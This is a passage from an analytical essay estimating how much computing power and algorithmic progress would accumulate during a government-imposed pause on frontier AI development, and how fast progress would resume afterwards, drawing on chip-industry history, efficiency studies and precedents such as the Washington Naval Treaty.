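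Revenue from existing models would pay for some new computing power, but probably not enough to keep building at the present pace. If equipment lasts five years, an industry that spends $1 trillion a year on it must eventually earn at least $1 trillion a year to cover that cost, before paying for staff or electricity. For comparison, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Revenue has grown very quickly, but investors would have less reason to bet on continued growth if they expected models to stay the same for five years.

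Still, this winter would differ from the AI winters of the 1970s and late 1980s, when funders left because the technology had disappointed them. The products would still work and have paying customers, and a government rule would be holding back investment. Investors could expect better models again once the rule was lifted, and if they believed an announced end date, some would start building before it.

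Earlier slumps in the chip industry suggest that sales recover within a few years. World semiconductor sales fell by about a third in 2001, after the dot-com boom, and passed their old peak in 2004. They fell by 9 percent in 2009 and rose by about 32 percent the next year. In 2023 they fell by 8 percent, then reached a new record in 2024.

Spending on new chipmaking equipment, however, recovered far more slowly after 2000. It fell by more than half in two years and did not set a new record until 2017. This is the best historical support for wolajacy's argument. Chipmakers had built far too much capacity in the boom, so they could meet demand for years without expanding much, and they had become more cautious about expanding. After an AI pause, demand for computing could likewise recover well before anyone wanted to finance another trillion dollars of factories and data centers.

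*Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) argues that there is little risk that stopping AI development would prevent it from restarting for an extremely long time. Grace reasons that people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable, and that there is no reason to think future societies would be so much less able to act than ours. History supports this claim better than it supports the prediction of a lasting winter. But Grace's view is also consistent with investment taking five or ten years after a restart to regain its old rate, which would be a serious setback for anyone who wanted the benefits of AI sooner.

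Moore's law also depends more on investment than wolajacy's essay suggests. Chip designers and manufacturers pay for each new generation out of their sales, and AI chips now make up a large part of those sales. In a long slump, both the number of chips and their rate of improvement could fall, so the 2.5 in the table may be too high.

### If governments stop chip production

Some advocates of a pause want to prevent the overhang by stopping the production of new AI chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe such a moratorium in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They argue that the computing power needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Production depends on a few dozen advanced fabs (chip factories), which are large, expensive and fragile.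 Rival countries could use satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a fab had closed, without inspecting what anybody was computing.

Barnett and his coauthors think such a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly even without limits on existing chips or algorithm research. That estimate seems optimistic if algorithms keep improving. They also suggest that a country might even impose the moratorium unilaterally as a last resort.

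If production and deliveries stopped at once, the stock would shrink by 10 percent a year, to 0.9 after one year, 0.73 after three and 0.59 after five. A more realistic ban would let customers receive the chips already in production. If those amounted to half a year's deliveries, or 0.31, the stock would first rise to 1.21, then fall to 0.98 by the end of the third year and 0.79 by the end of the fifth. Under a ban lasting decades, most chips would wear out. Governments could also allow enough production to replace broken chips. This would keep the stock at 1 and maintain manufacturing skills at some of the factories, but inspectors would have to count chips instead of just checking that the factories were shut.

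All these versions would leave little or no hardware overhang, and after a few years the world might have less computing power than at the start. A developer could still repeat its last training run by taking chips from other uses, but much larger runs would require the world to start making chips again.

### What the hardware industry would forget

Building more computing power takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for each stage and what might change them after a pause.

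| What a restart would need | Usual lead time | What a pause might change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from working factories | About 6 months | Longer if every developer orders at once |
| A data center | 1 to 2 years | Shorter where a half-built site survives |
| A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years | Shorter if owners kept their grid connections |
| A major upgrade of a fab | About 2 years | Longer if equipment makers have shrunk |
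| A new leading-edge fab | 4 to 5 years | Shorter if a cancelled project left a building |

Money and urgency can shorten some of these times. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one or two years is usual. Adding chipmaking capacity is harder to speed up. ASML, the largest equipment supplier, takes 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, and the chipmaker then has to install them and reduce the share of faulty chips to an acceptable level.

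A cancelled factory can take years to revive even when the building is standing. Intel put up a large fab in Arizona called Fab 42, then decided in early 2014 to leave it empty because demand was weak. In 2017 it decided to finish the plant, and production began in 2020. Half-finished data centers would probably be quicker to revive, since they are simpler and their equipment is easier to buy.

Suppliers can disappear altogether. A slump in the computer memory market bankrupted the German maker Qimonda in 2009, and its Dresden plant later switched to making power chips. The Japanese maker Elpida went bankrupt in 2012, but the American company Micron bought it and continued making memory at its Hiroshima plant, so the industry kept Elpida's skilled workers and capacity.

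Memory could be one of the tighter limits on a restart. Epoch AI reports that memory and packaging (joining processors and memory into a finished chip), not processors, limited AI chip output in 2025. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking thin memory chips. Samsung reportedly cut back its team for this product in 2019 because it expected little demand. When the AI boom came, its rival SK Hynix took most of the market, and Nvidia did not approve Samsung's most advanced version at the time for use in its chips until 2025. Samsung kept making ordinary memory in huge quantities throughout, so it lost a specialized skill rather than its general ability to make memory.

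How much know-how the hardware industry lost would depend heavily on whether its factories had other work. In an investment slump, leading-edge fabs would still make processors for phones and laptops, so most of their engineers would stay in practice. Skill in making memory and packaging for AI chips would be more at risk. A ban on all new cutting-edge chips would do much more damage. Idle fabs still need clean air, stable temperatures and regular maintenance, and owners with nothing to sell might not pay for that for long. If owners maintained the plants and kept the workers employed, production might resume within a year. If they sold the equipment, restarting would take at least two years. If they let the plants decay, the time needed to build a new fab would be a better estimate.

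After a slump or a ban, the stock of chips would grow slowly at first. In the slump scenario, by the end of the fifth year, factories make a quarter as many chips as before the pause. Restarting idle production lines could raise output within months, but further growth would require new equipment, and then more buildings and power. A company that started planning a very large data center when the pause ended might not train on it for two or three years, so its first training runs would use existing chips.

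### Switching chips from customers to training

How much of the accumulated stock developers can use immediately depends on how quickly they can move chips from serving customers to training. The chips are rarely the obstacle. An H100 can do both jobs, and Epoch AI notes that 8-bit number formats are now widely used for inference and, at the leading companies, for training.

Some developers already move chips between serving customers and developing models every day. DeepSeek wrote in 2025 that it used all its machines to serve customers during the day and moved some to research and training at night, when demand fell. A developer with a suitable cluster could probably switch part of it to training and begin small runs within days. A very large run would need more time for testing, because one faulty machine can interrupt thousands of others.

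The network between the chips is a bigger problem. A model serving customers may need only a handful of chips, or a few dozen, to work closely together, and each group can run independently. But in a large pretraining run, tens of thousands of chips must exchange results every few seconds. A company that built a data center during a long pause would have little reason to pay for a network that can handle this. Adding one later could take several months, mostly to wait for switches and cables and then install them.

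Developers could partly work around this. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, so the chips do not all have to be in one building. In reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, much of the work is inference, because the model has to generate attempts. Scattered serving clusters could generate them while a better-connected cluster updated the weights.

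A long pause might also change how chips are designed. Li found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 for raw computing power. This suggests that newer hardware is improving faster at serving models than at arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with American export rules for China, is an extreme example. It does about 15 percent as many operations per second as an H100 but moves data to and from memory slightly faster, so it is good at running models and poor at training them. If chips were bought only to serve customers for five years, more of them might be designed this way, and the stock available for training would grow more slowly than the table suggests.

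Barnett and his coauthors list a deliberate version of this among their technical measures, which is to build chips that cannot train models efficiently. If governments required such chips during a pause, the industry could keep expanding its service to customers without adding much to the hardware overhang. But companies could still switch the chips they already own to training as easily as before, and nobody has ruled out that designers could find a way to train on the new ones.

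For ordinary chips, switching would probably take days in the best-connected clusters and a few months elsewhere. Staffing could take longer. By the estimates in the previous section, an intact team would be ready to start pretraining one to three months after a restart, when some of the networks might still need work. A team that had broken up would need seven to 14 months, by which time most of the hardware would be ready.

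## How much would algorithms improve while large training runs were banned?

While new chips accumulated, researchers could keep looking for ways to train better models with the same computing power. They usually measure this progress by how much less computing power is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

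The computing power needed to match a leading image classifier from 2012 fell 44-fold in seven years. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) warned that this figure might greatly understate progress because it leaves out abilities that older methods could not produce with any realistic amount of computing power.

### Why do the estimates differ so much?

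The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models and concluded that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. MIRI's draft agreement relies on this figure.

Later studies used other methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put scores from many tests on one scale and looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, inferred progress from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly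 data*, trained their own small models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focused mainly on the cost of running a finished model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, reviewed the training estimates and offered a new guess.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year |
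|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold (2 to 50) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
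| Tadepalli | Running a model at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold |

Part of the disagreement comes from poor data, since companies rarely publish how much computing power they used. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the computing power for training. Treating that difference as one month of algorithmic progress would imply a 244-million-fold gain a year. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports an argument by Whitfill that this assumption could make the study's estimate as much as nine times too high.

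The estimates also mix better algorithms with better training data. Patel and Han combined each year's public training methods with each year's public collections of text. In their largest runs, six years of progress made training 12 times as efficient through better data and 3.7 times as efficient through better model designs. Millidge (2025) had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explained most of the gains, though he saw signs that new algorithms were starting to matter more.

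### What did past inventions cost?

Progress would slow sharply during a pause if researchers needed frontier-scale experiments to find better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) looked at how much computing past inventions had taken. Barnett, who also helped draft MIRI's agreement, chose two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because their developers had described the training in detail. From the reports on these models and three predecessors, he listed 36 pretraining methods the developers had used. They ranged from the Transformer, the basic design of modern language models, to ways of splitting a training run across many chips.

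For each method, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison. He also recorded the speed of the hardware. Training the models in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no computing, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, which a short test can confirm. A few of those tests still required as much hardware as several hundred H100s.

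Barnett then found that about half of the methods would have fitted under a cap equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, and about half under a cap of eight H100s. Half of the methods took fewer than 10^21 operations, which eight H100s can do in about four days at the speed assumed earlier for a training run. Judging by his list, MIRI's training thresholds would also have done little by themselves. Two-thirds of the methods took fewer than 10^22 operations in total, so none of their training runs would have needed approval, and no method took as many as 10^24, the level at which the draft prohibits a single run. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

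That conclusion may not hold for much longer. Among methods that took a significant amount of computing, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the typical new method in 2028 would take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s.

The study also counts only published successes, omitting failed experiments, later checks at larger scale, post-training, and whatever the most secretive companies invented. These omissions could be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. On the other hand, the inventors had little reason to save computing power, and researchers under a cap would stop unpromising experiments sooner.

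### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found more reason to think that caps would matter. They removed improvements from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same error. They also compared it with an LSTM, the older design that Transformers replaced. Together, all the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous allowances for methods they had not tested, the total gain was less than 100-fold, while the 2024 study implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

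They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from about sixfold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to the large runs of 2023, this growth explains most of the missing gain. The other big contribution came from the "Chinchilla" result of 2022, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. They warn that limits on computing may substantially slow algorithmic progress, because developers could not get these gains in small runs and might not notice them.

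This is a long extrapolation, because their largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the scale they were trying to explain. But the older estimates are not strong evidence against it. The 2024 study left out changes of this kind because they looked negligible in its data, and Ho, Denain and colleagues had too few models to test for them.

The two studies can be reconciled because inventing a method can take far less computing than benefiting from it. The Transformer's inventors needed only one machine, and the advantage of their design kept growing for years as developers trained larger models. A cap in 2017 would not have prevented the invention, but developers would not have seen most of its value until the cap ended. The Chinchilla result was much harder to find with small experiments. Earlier researchers had misjudged the balance between model size and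 training text partly because their models were small, and correcting the mistake took about 10^23 operations, more than 2,000 times as many as the Transformer paper used.

### What would get better during the pause?

Developers would mostly have to save better pretraining methods for after the ban. Suppose the best existing model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and a cap limits new runs to 10^24. Methods would have to become 300 times as efficient before a new model could match the old one. If efficiency tripled every year, that would take about five years. If the cap instead equaled the largest past run, developers could use every improvement to train a better model immediately. If all computing had to serve customers, they could do only theoretical work on pretraining, without running experiments.

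Post-training could raise the capability level much sooner. OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and post-training drove the company's gains for 18 months, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did about as well on some tests as models with ten times as much pretraining would have. A cap that covered only pretraining would still allow this kind of improvement. A cap on all the operations used to train a model, including those that produced its original weights, would prevent further training of the most capable models because they would already exceed it.

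Engineers could also improve the software around a fixed model, for example by giving it better search tools or a way to divide a task among several copies. This would raise capability right away in any pause that kept models in service. Epoch AI cites a rough estimate that individual improvements made after pretraining usually help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. Some of those improvements were to the surrounding software.

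Cheaper inference helps less directly, by letting people run more copies of a model or have it think for longer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, attributes most of the recent savings to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. A rule reserving all computing for serving customers would stop distillation but not improvements to the code that runs a model. Distillation would add little to the algorithmic overhang, because it mainly reproduces abilities a larger model already has.

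### If governments banned the research too

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want their agreement to ban research as well as large training runs, because threefold annual progress in algorithms would make the agreement steadily harder to enforce. Each year, a secret project would need a third as many chips as the year before to reach a given capability, until ordinary consumer computers were enough. The group also worries about sudden jumps in progress and about new approaches to AI that need little computing from the start.

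The proposed research ban would also cover methods for training a model across many scattered sites, which could help people evade inspection, but not narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Developers could use only inspector-approved methods in the medium-sized runs that the agreement permits, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

A small group could probably break such a ban without being caught. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s. Testing an idea at large scale is easier to detect, and inspectors who reviewed the code on known clusters could stop a secret group from using those clusters for its final training run. He is most concerned about secret data centers, particularly once AI systems can do the research and a project no longer needs human experts.

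Most researchers would probably obey a ban, because prison sentences and a loss of funding would deter them even if inspectors missed many small experiments. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative, and it depends on how seriously governments enforce the law.

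Ideas that companies had not published before the ban would fade more slowly than the skills described earlier. Many are short enough to remember or pass on in a conversation, which also makes them hard to keep secret. Scher thinks publicly known methods may be several months behind the frontier. If so, losing every company's private methods would set the field back perhaps several months. Ideas developed during the ban would be more likely to be lost, because people working illegally would have good reason not to keep notes.

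### How much would accumulate?

Recent rates of algorithmic progress are a poor guide to progress during a pause, because they come from a period when the research workforce was growing very quickly. Tadepalli estimates that staff at frontier companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. If it had always grown that fast, all the research so far would equal about 14 months of work at today's pace. Another year at that pace would increase the total by 86 percent, and each later year would add a smaller percentage.

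Tadepalli also estimates that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient with each doubling of cumulative research. For a pause of T years, this gives

efficiency gain = (1 + 0.86 × effort × T)^1.07,

where effort is the amount of research each year as a share of its level when the pause began. The top row of the table shows what would happen if the workforce kept growing, and the other rows use the formula.

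| Research effort | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.4-fold a year | 2.5 | 16 | 100 |
| Stays at its starting level | 1.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Falls to 10 percent | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

A cap on training runs would probably produce a result between the first two rows. Companies might hire few new researchers, but they could speed up algorithmic progress by giving existing ones more chips and more help from AI agents. The lack of large experiments would slow it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use a model in which algorithmic progress depends entirely on the computing power available for experiments, an assumption they admit is contestable.

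The figures are very uncertain. Across Tadepalli's range for the return on research, three years of constant research effort would make training 1.8 to 25 times as efficient. The estimate is also based mainly on the cost of running models, not training them. Even so, a research ban that most people obeyed would leave a much smaller algorithmic overhang than a cap would.

### Would the new methods work at full scale?

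Methods that researchers had tested only on small models would help large models less than they had helped small ones. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Careful filtering of training text may be one of them. Patel and Han suggest that filtering helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste, and that a large model may do better with a larger amount of lower-quality text.

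Improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that the individual gains from the changes they tested multiplied to 21.7x, but all the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9x.

Suppose researchers find ten methods during a pause, each of which makes small runs 1.5 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, the ten together are worth a factor of 58. If half of the methods fail at full scale, the factor falls to 7.6, and if the rest overlap as much as the changes in that experiment did, it falls to about four. The failure rate is a guess, because there seem to be no published figures on how many methods that work in small runs also work at full scale.

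Some methods would work better on large models than researchers expected. One that looked barely worth using on small models might even turn out to be as important as the Transformer. But researchers would be less likely to look for such methods under a long cap, because methods suited to small runs would be more immediately useful.

Once the pause ended, developers could find out fairly quickly which methods work. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can do 10^25 operations in about three days, so it could test ten methods separately at that scale in a month. Some problems might appear only in a full run 30 times as large, so a cautious developer would first add a few well-tested methods to a familiar training recipe and leave the others for later models.

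## Would progress jump to the old trend or resume where it stopped?

Suppose a pause lasts from the start of 2027 to the start of 2030. When it ends, developers might soon have models as good as those they would have built by 2030 without a pause. Or they might resume where they stopped, reaching in 2031 what they would otherwise have reached in 2028, and remain three years behind. Zach Stein-Perlman described these two simple scenarios in *Cruxes for overhang*, published in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts. He thought the truth lay somewhere between them but did not know where.

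### What each model requires

Progress could return fully to the old trend only if chips and methods kept improving at their old rate during the pause. A training run's result would also have to depend only on the chips and methods available at the time, so that a team lost nothing by skipping the models it would have built during the pause. Finally, the restriction would have to end suddenly, because if a government raised its cap on training runs a little each year, developers would use the accumulated computing power gradually.

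Progress would resume where it stopped if chips and methods had also stopped improving, or if each new model depended on experience with the one before. Stein-Perlman expects a training run of 10^28 FLOP to go better for a developer that did one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. Better models also lead to further progress, because they bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. A pause would interrupt some of this, which in his view makes a full return to the trend even less realistic.

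He suggests that one way to choose between the models is to ask how good a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if trained in 2018. Estimates of algorithmic progress allow a rough answer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run of the same size in 2018 would have been about as effective as a 2022 run with an eightieth of the computing power. That is close to the computing power used for GPT-3, so even with enough chips for a run of GPT-4's size, the result in 2018 might have been a little better than GPT-3 and far worse than GPT-4.

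More computing power seems to improve models predictably when the methods stay the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares small and large models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It measures them by time horizon, the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose in a roughly straight line with training compute, over about four orders of magnitude. This favors a jump, since a developer with 50 times the computing power could expect a correspondingly better model. But the line leveled off somewhat at the top, the comparison covers only two families, and neither developer had gone years without large training runs.

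A model by the economist Li Gan falls between the two simple ones. In Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it is developing new models, and quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles the speed of research. After a pause the company doesn't jump, but it moves faster than it would have at the same stage without one. Gan's formula for the delay is

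2^(new date) = 2^(old date) + 2^(start of pause) × (2^(length of pause) − 1),

with all times in years. Suppose that a company would have needed 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, and that it pauses for a year at the beginning. Its next advance comes 12 months late. The one due after a year comes seven months late, and the last comes only about five months late.

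These figures depend on very fast growth in computing power. If computing power grew 1.9-fold a year during and after the pause, as in the slower of the two earlier building scenarios, and the original schedule were still 18 months, the last advance would come about eight months late. The model also allows no time for rebuilding, so it leaves out the effect of anything people might forget.

A company also doesn't have to catch up. Gan points out that a company that waited a year could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for something else. The accumulated chips would limit how fast developers could go, and competition or regulation would determine how close they came to that limit.

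### Has any other technology jumped after a pause?

Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical examples of overhang in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), and summarized his answer as "No."

He looked through several hundred graphs. Most came from a database of 135 entries, which usually give a technology's cost and output over time. The rest came from 21 case studies of record performance. He searched for graphs that showed a clear trend, then a halt, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found one, he asked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the halt, and whether better inputs had caused the rapid growth. He also looked for technologies that a government had banned and later fully allowed again.

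The closest match was the land speed record. Drivers raised it steadily until the Second World War interrupted them in 1939. Nobody set another record until 1947, and large gains did not resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Progress was then extremely fast for two years. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft in the meantime, so an important input had improved while the cars had not. Even so, the record did not quite get back to the old trend, and then it stalled again. Few people were trying to break the record, and engineers might have adopted jet engines much sooner in a more valuable technology.

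Optical cables are a closer match for a jump to the old trend. Their capacity grew steadily, stalled, and then rose quickly back to the trend. But engineers were free to keep working during the stall. The next generation of cable took longer and brought a bigger gain because it needed three changes at once, while earlier generations had mostly needed one. Particle accelerators also had slow and fast periods for technical reasons.

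Prohibition resembles a development pause more in law than in technology. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. Heninger could not find comparable figures for production costs before and after the ban. Americans drank less after it than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

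His last example is nuclear power plants, which were getting cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope to return to 1960s costs, perhaps a tenth of today's. If underlying progress had continued at the old rate, loosening the rules could make reactors about a million times cheaper, which nobody expects.

### The battleship holiday

A reader suggested the Washington Naval Treaty, a case that Heninger had not considered. The five main naval powers signed it in February 1922, limiting the total tonnage of their battleships and the size of new ones. The US Navy sank one unfinished battleship as a target and commissioned no new battleships between 1923 and 1941. The limits expired at the end of 1936, and the navies rearmed.

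The first American battleships built after the break had a top speed of 28 knots, compared with 21 for the last class before it. The increase could be catch-up growth, since engines had improved during the break. But Britain's *Hood*, finished in 1920, could already reach about 31 knots, so part of the increase came from what the US Navy chose to build.

An announced end date can shorten a restart because people can begin rebuilding capability during the pause. Britain had not built a battleship since the *Nelson* class of the 1920s, and its navy could not begin building new ones until January 1937, but designers started work on them in 1933, according to Naval Gazing's *The King George V class*. The *King George V* then took less than four years to build, slightly less time than the *Nelson*.

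The American fleet as a whole grew more dramatically, but its growth is weak evidence about accumulated technology. One set of figures has its total tonnage growing almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Heninger found data on many navies that seemed to show catch-up growth in the United States and perhaps Italy, but not in the other great powers. The blogger who writes Naval Gazing, a blog about naval history, then persuaded him that the data were unreliable. They mixed warships with support vessels and ships in reserve, and some numbers seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Countries also build warships when they expect to fight, so the United States would have built a very large fleet during the war even if it had never signed a treaty.

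Heninger still thinks that a jump in AI capability is plausible, but that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if governments lifted the ban at all.

### How much does the search show?

Heninger's search shows that long halts followed by a return to the old trend are rare, but mainly because long halts imposed from outside are rare. The relevant number is how often such halts led to rapid growth. This can't be calculated from his search, because he looked for the shape of a jump first and investigated causes afterwards. He mentions that many technologies paused and then grew at a similar or slower rate, but not how many of those pauses had an outside cause. Stein-Perlman also doubted that good precedents exist, because they would need an equivalent of training compute that keeps growing until an outside event stops its use.

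Heninger's reasons for expecting slower progress are more persuasive than the count of examples. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. In 1974 American biologists temporarily stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt in 1975, and some restrictions remain. Investors and talented people would also leave AI during a ban, and the talented people would return more slowly than the investors.

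His evidence on whether bans last is mixed. He cites research which found that about 40 percent of policies that narrowly won state referendums were still in force a century later, but that nearly all the repeals came in the first few decades. A ten-year ban on AI development could easily end, and a shift in relations with a rival could end it suddenly.

The main objection to applying these precedents to AI is that AI may have a different bottleneck. A commenter at AI Impacts argued that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, so nothing builds up when that research stops. AI might instead depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains frontier models.

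This is a good reason to expect some catch-up, but cheaper computing power would bring only a small part of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has grown by only 49 percent a year since 2023, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. On a fixed budget, a developer could have expanded its training runs only about 1.5-fold a year. The rest of the growth came from spending, which a pause could interrupt.

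The builders of fast cars could wait for jet engines because air forces and airlines were paying for the engines. Heninger notes that AI developers are among the main customers for the chips they use, so a slump in AI could slow the chips' improvement too. The objection is therefore strongest if customers keep paying for existing models during a pause, and much weaker if investment collapses.

### A formula for the balance

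Both simple models are special cases of a formula with three inputs. Let T be the length of the pause in years, R the rebuild time, and s the share of normal growth in effective compute that continues during the pause. Growth is measured in logarithms because it compounds, so going from 1 to 10 counts as the same amount of progress as going from 10 to 100.

If effective compute normally grows g-fold a year and grows only p-fold a year during the pause, then s = log p ÷ log g. The formula assumes that developers build nothing better than their old models until the rebuild is complete, while chips and methods go on improving at the slower rate. At that point,

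progress waiting = s × (T + R)

lasting delay = (1 − s) × (T + R)

The progress waiting is how far developers could catch up once they were ready, and the lasting delay is how far behind the old trend they would still be afterwards. Both are measured in years of normal progress. There is no lasting delay if s = 1 and no progress waiting if s = 0.

Suppose effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year. This assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year and that training compute grows fourfold, the rate since 2018 according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*.

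Suppose also that effective compute grows threefold a year during the pause, about 1.5-fold from cheaper chips and twofold from better methods. Then s = log 3 ÷ log 12, or about 0.44. If the pause lasts three years and the rebuild takes six months, 3.5 years pass before developers can advance again. About 1.5 years of normal progress are then available, which leaves a delay of about two years.

Developers could start with 47 times as much effective compute as they had before the pause, whereas the old trend would have given them about 6,000 times as much. Time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, 1.5 years of progress would make them about six times as long. If a model could do a day's work before the pause, its successor might be able to do more than a week's work.

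### Low, middle and high estimates

The same calculation works for other pauses, but its results are estimates because the inputs are judgments based on evidence about chips, methods and lost skills. All three cases assume a normal growth rate of 15-fold a year, the product of fivefold growth in training compute and threefold growth in the efficiency of methods.

In the low case, investment slumps and a ban cuts algorithm research by 90 percent. In the middle case, companies buy as many chips each year as they did before the pause, each year's chips are 1.35 times as good as the previous year's, and research continues at its starting level. The low and middle cases count only the square root of the gain from research, since some methods would overlap or fail at full scale. In the high case, the number of chips sold rises by 25 percent a year for five years, then stays level, methods become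 twice as efficient every year, and all of them work at full scale.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power after 1, 5 and 10 years | 1.3, 2.5, 9.6-fold | 1.7, 7.8, 37-fold | 1.9, 18, 109-fold |
| Usable gain from methods after 1, 5 and 10 years | 1.05, 1.2, 1.4-fold | 1.4, 2.4, 3.4-fold | 2, 32, 1,024-fold |
| Share of normal growth that continues (s) | About 0.1 throughout | 0.33, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.50, 0.47, 0.43 |
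| Rebuild time (R) | 6 months, 2 years, 4 years | 3 months, 1 year, 2 years | 1 month, 3 months, 6 months |

After five years in the middle case, for example, effective compute is 7.8 × 2.4, or about 19 times its starting level. At the normal rate, that growth would have taken 1.1 years. Dividing 1.1 years by five years gives s = 0.22.

The short rebuild times assume that companies keep their teams together, as the weapons laboratories did during the testing moratorium. A year is about what a dispersed AI team might need to prepare for a large training run, and two years is about what xAI took to reach the frontier. The four years in the low case allow for a restart as slow as some of the industrial ones, though without the need to build new plants. Low growth and a long rebuild go together because a slump or a research ban would also break up teams.

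| Length of pause | Case | Progress waiting | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Low | 2 months | 16 months |
| 1 year | Middle | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1 year | High | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 5 years | Low | 0.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | Middle | 1.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 5 years | High | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 years | Low | 1.4 years | 12.6 years |
| 10 years | Middle | 2.2 years | 9.8 years |
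| 10 years | High | 4.5 years | 6.0 years |

Even in the high cases, developers make up at most about half of the lost progress. In the middle cases, the pause delays progress by nearly its full length, because the time needed to rebuild roughly cancels the benefit of the accumulated chips and methods. There would still be a jump, because after a five-year pause in the middle case, developers would have more than a year's worth of progress available as soon as they had rebuilt their teams.

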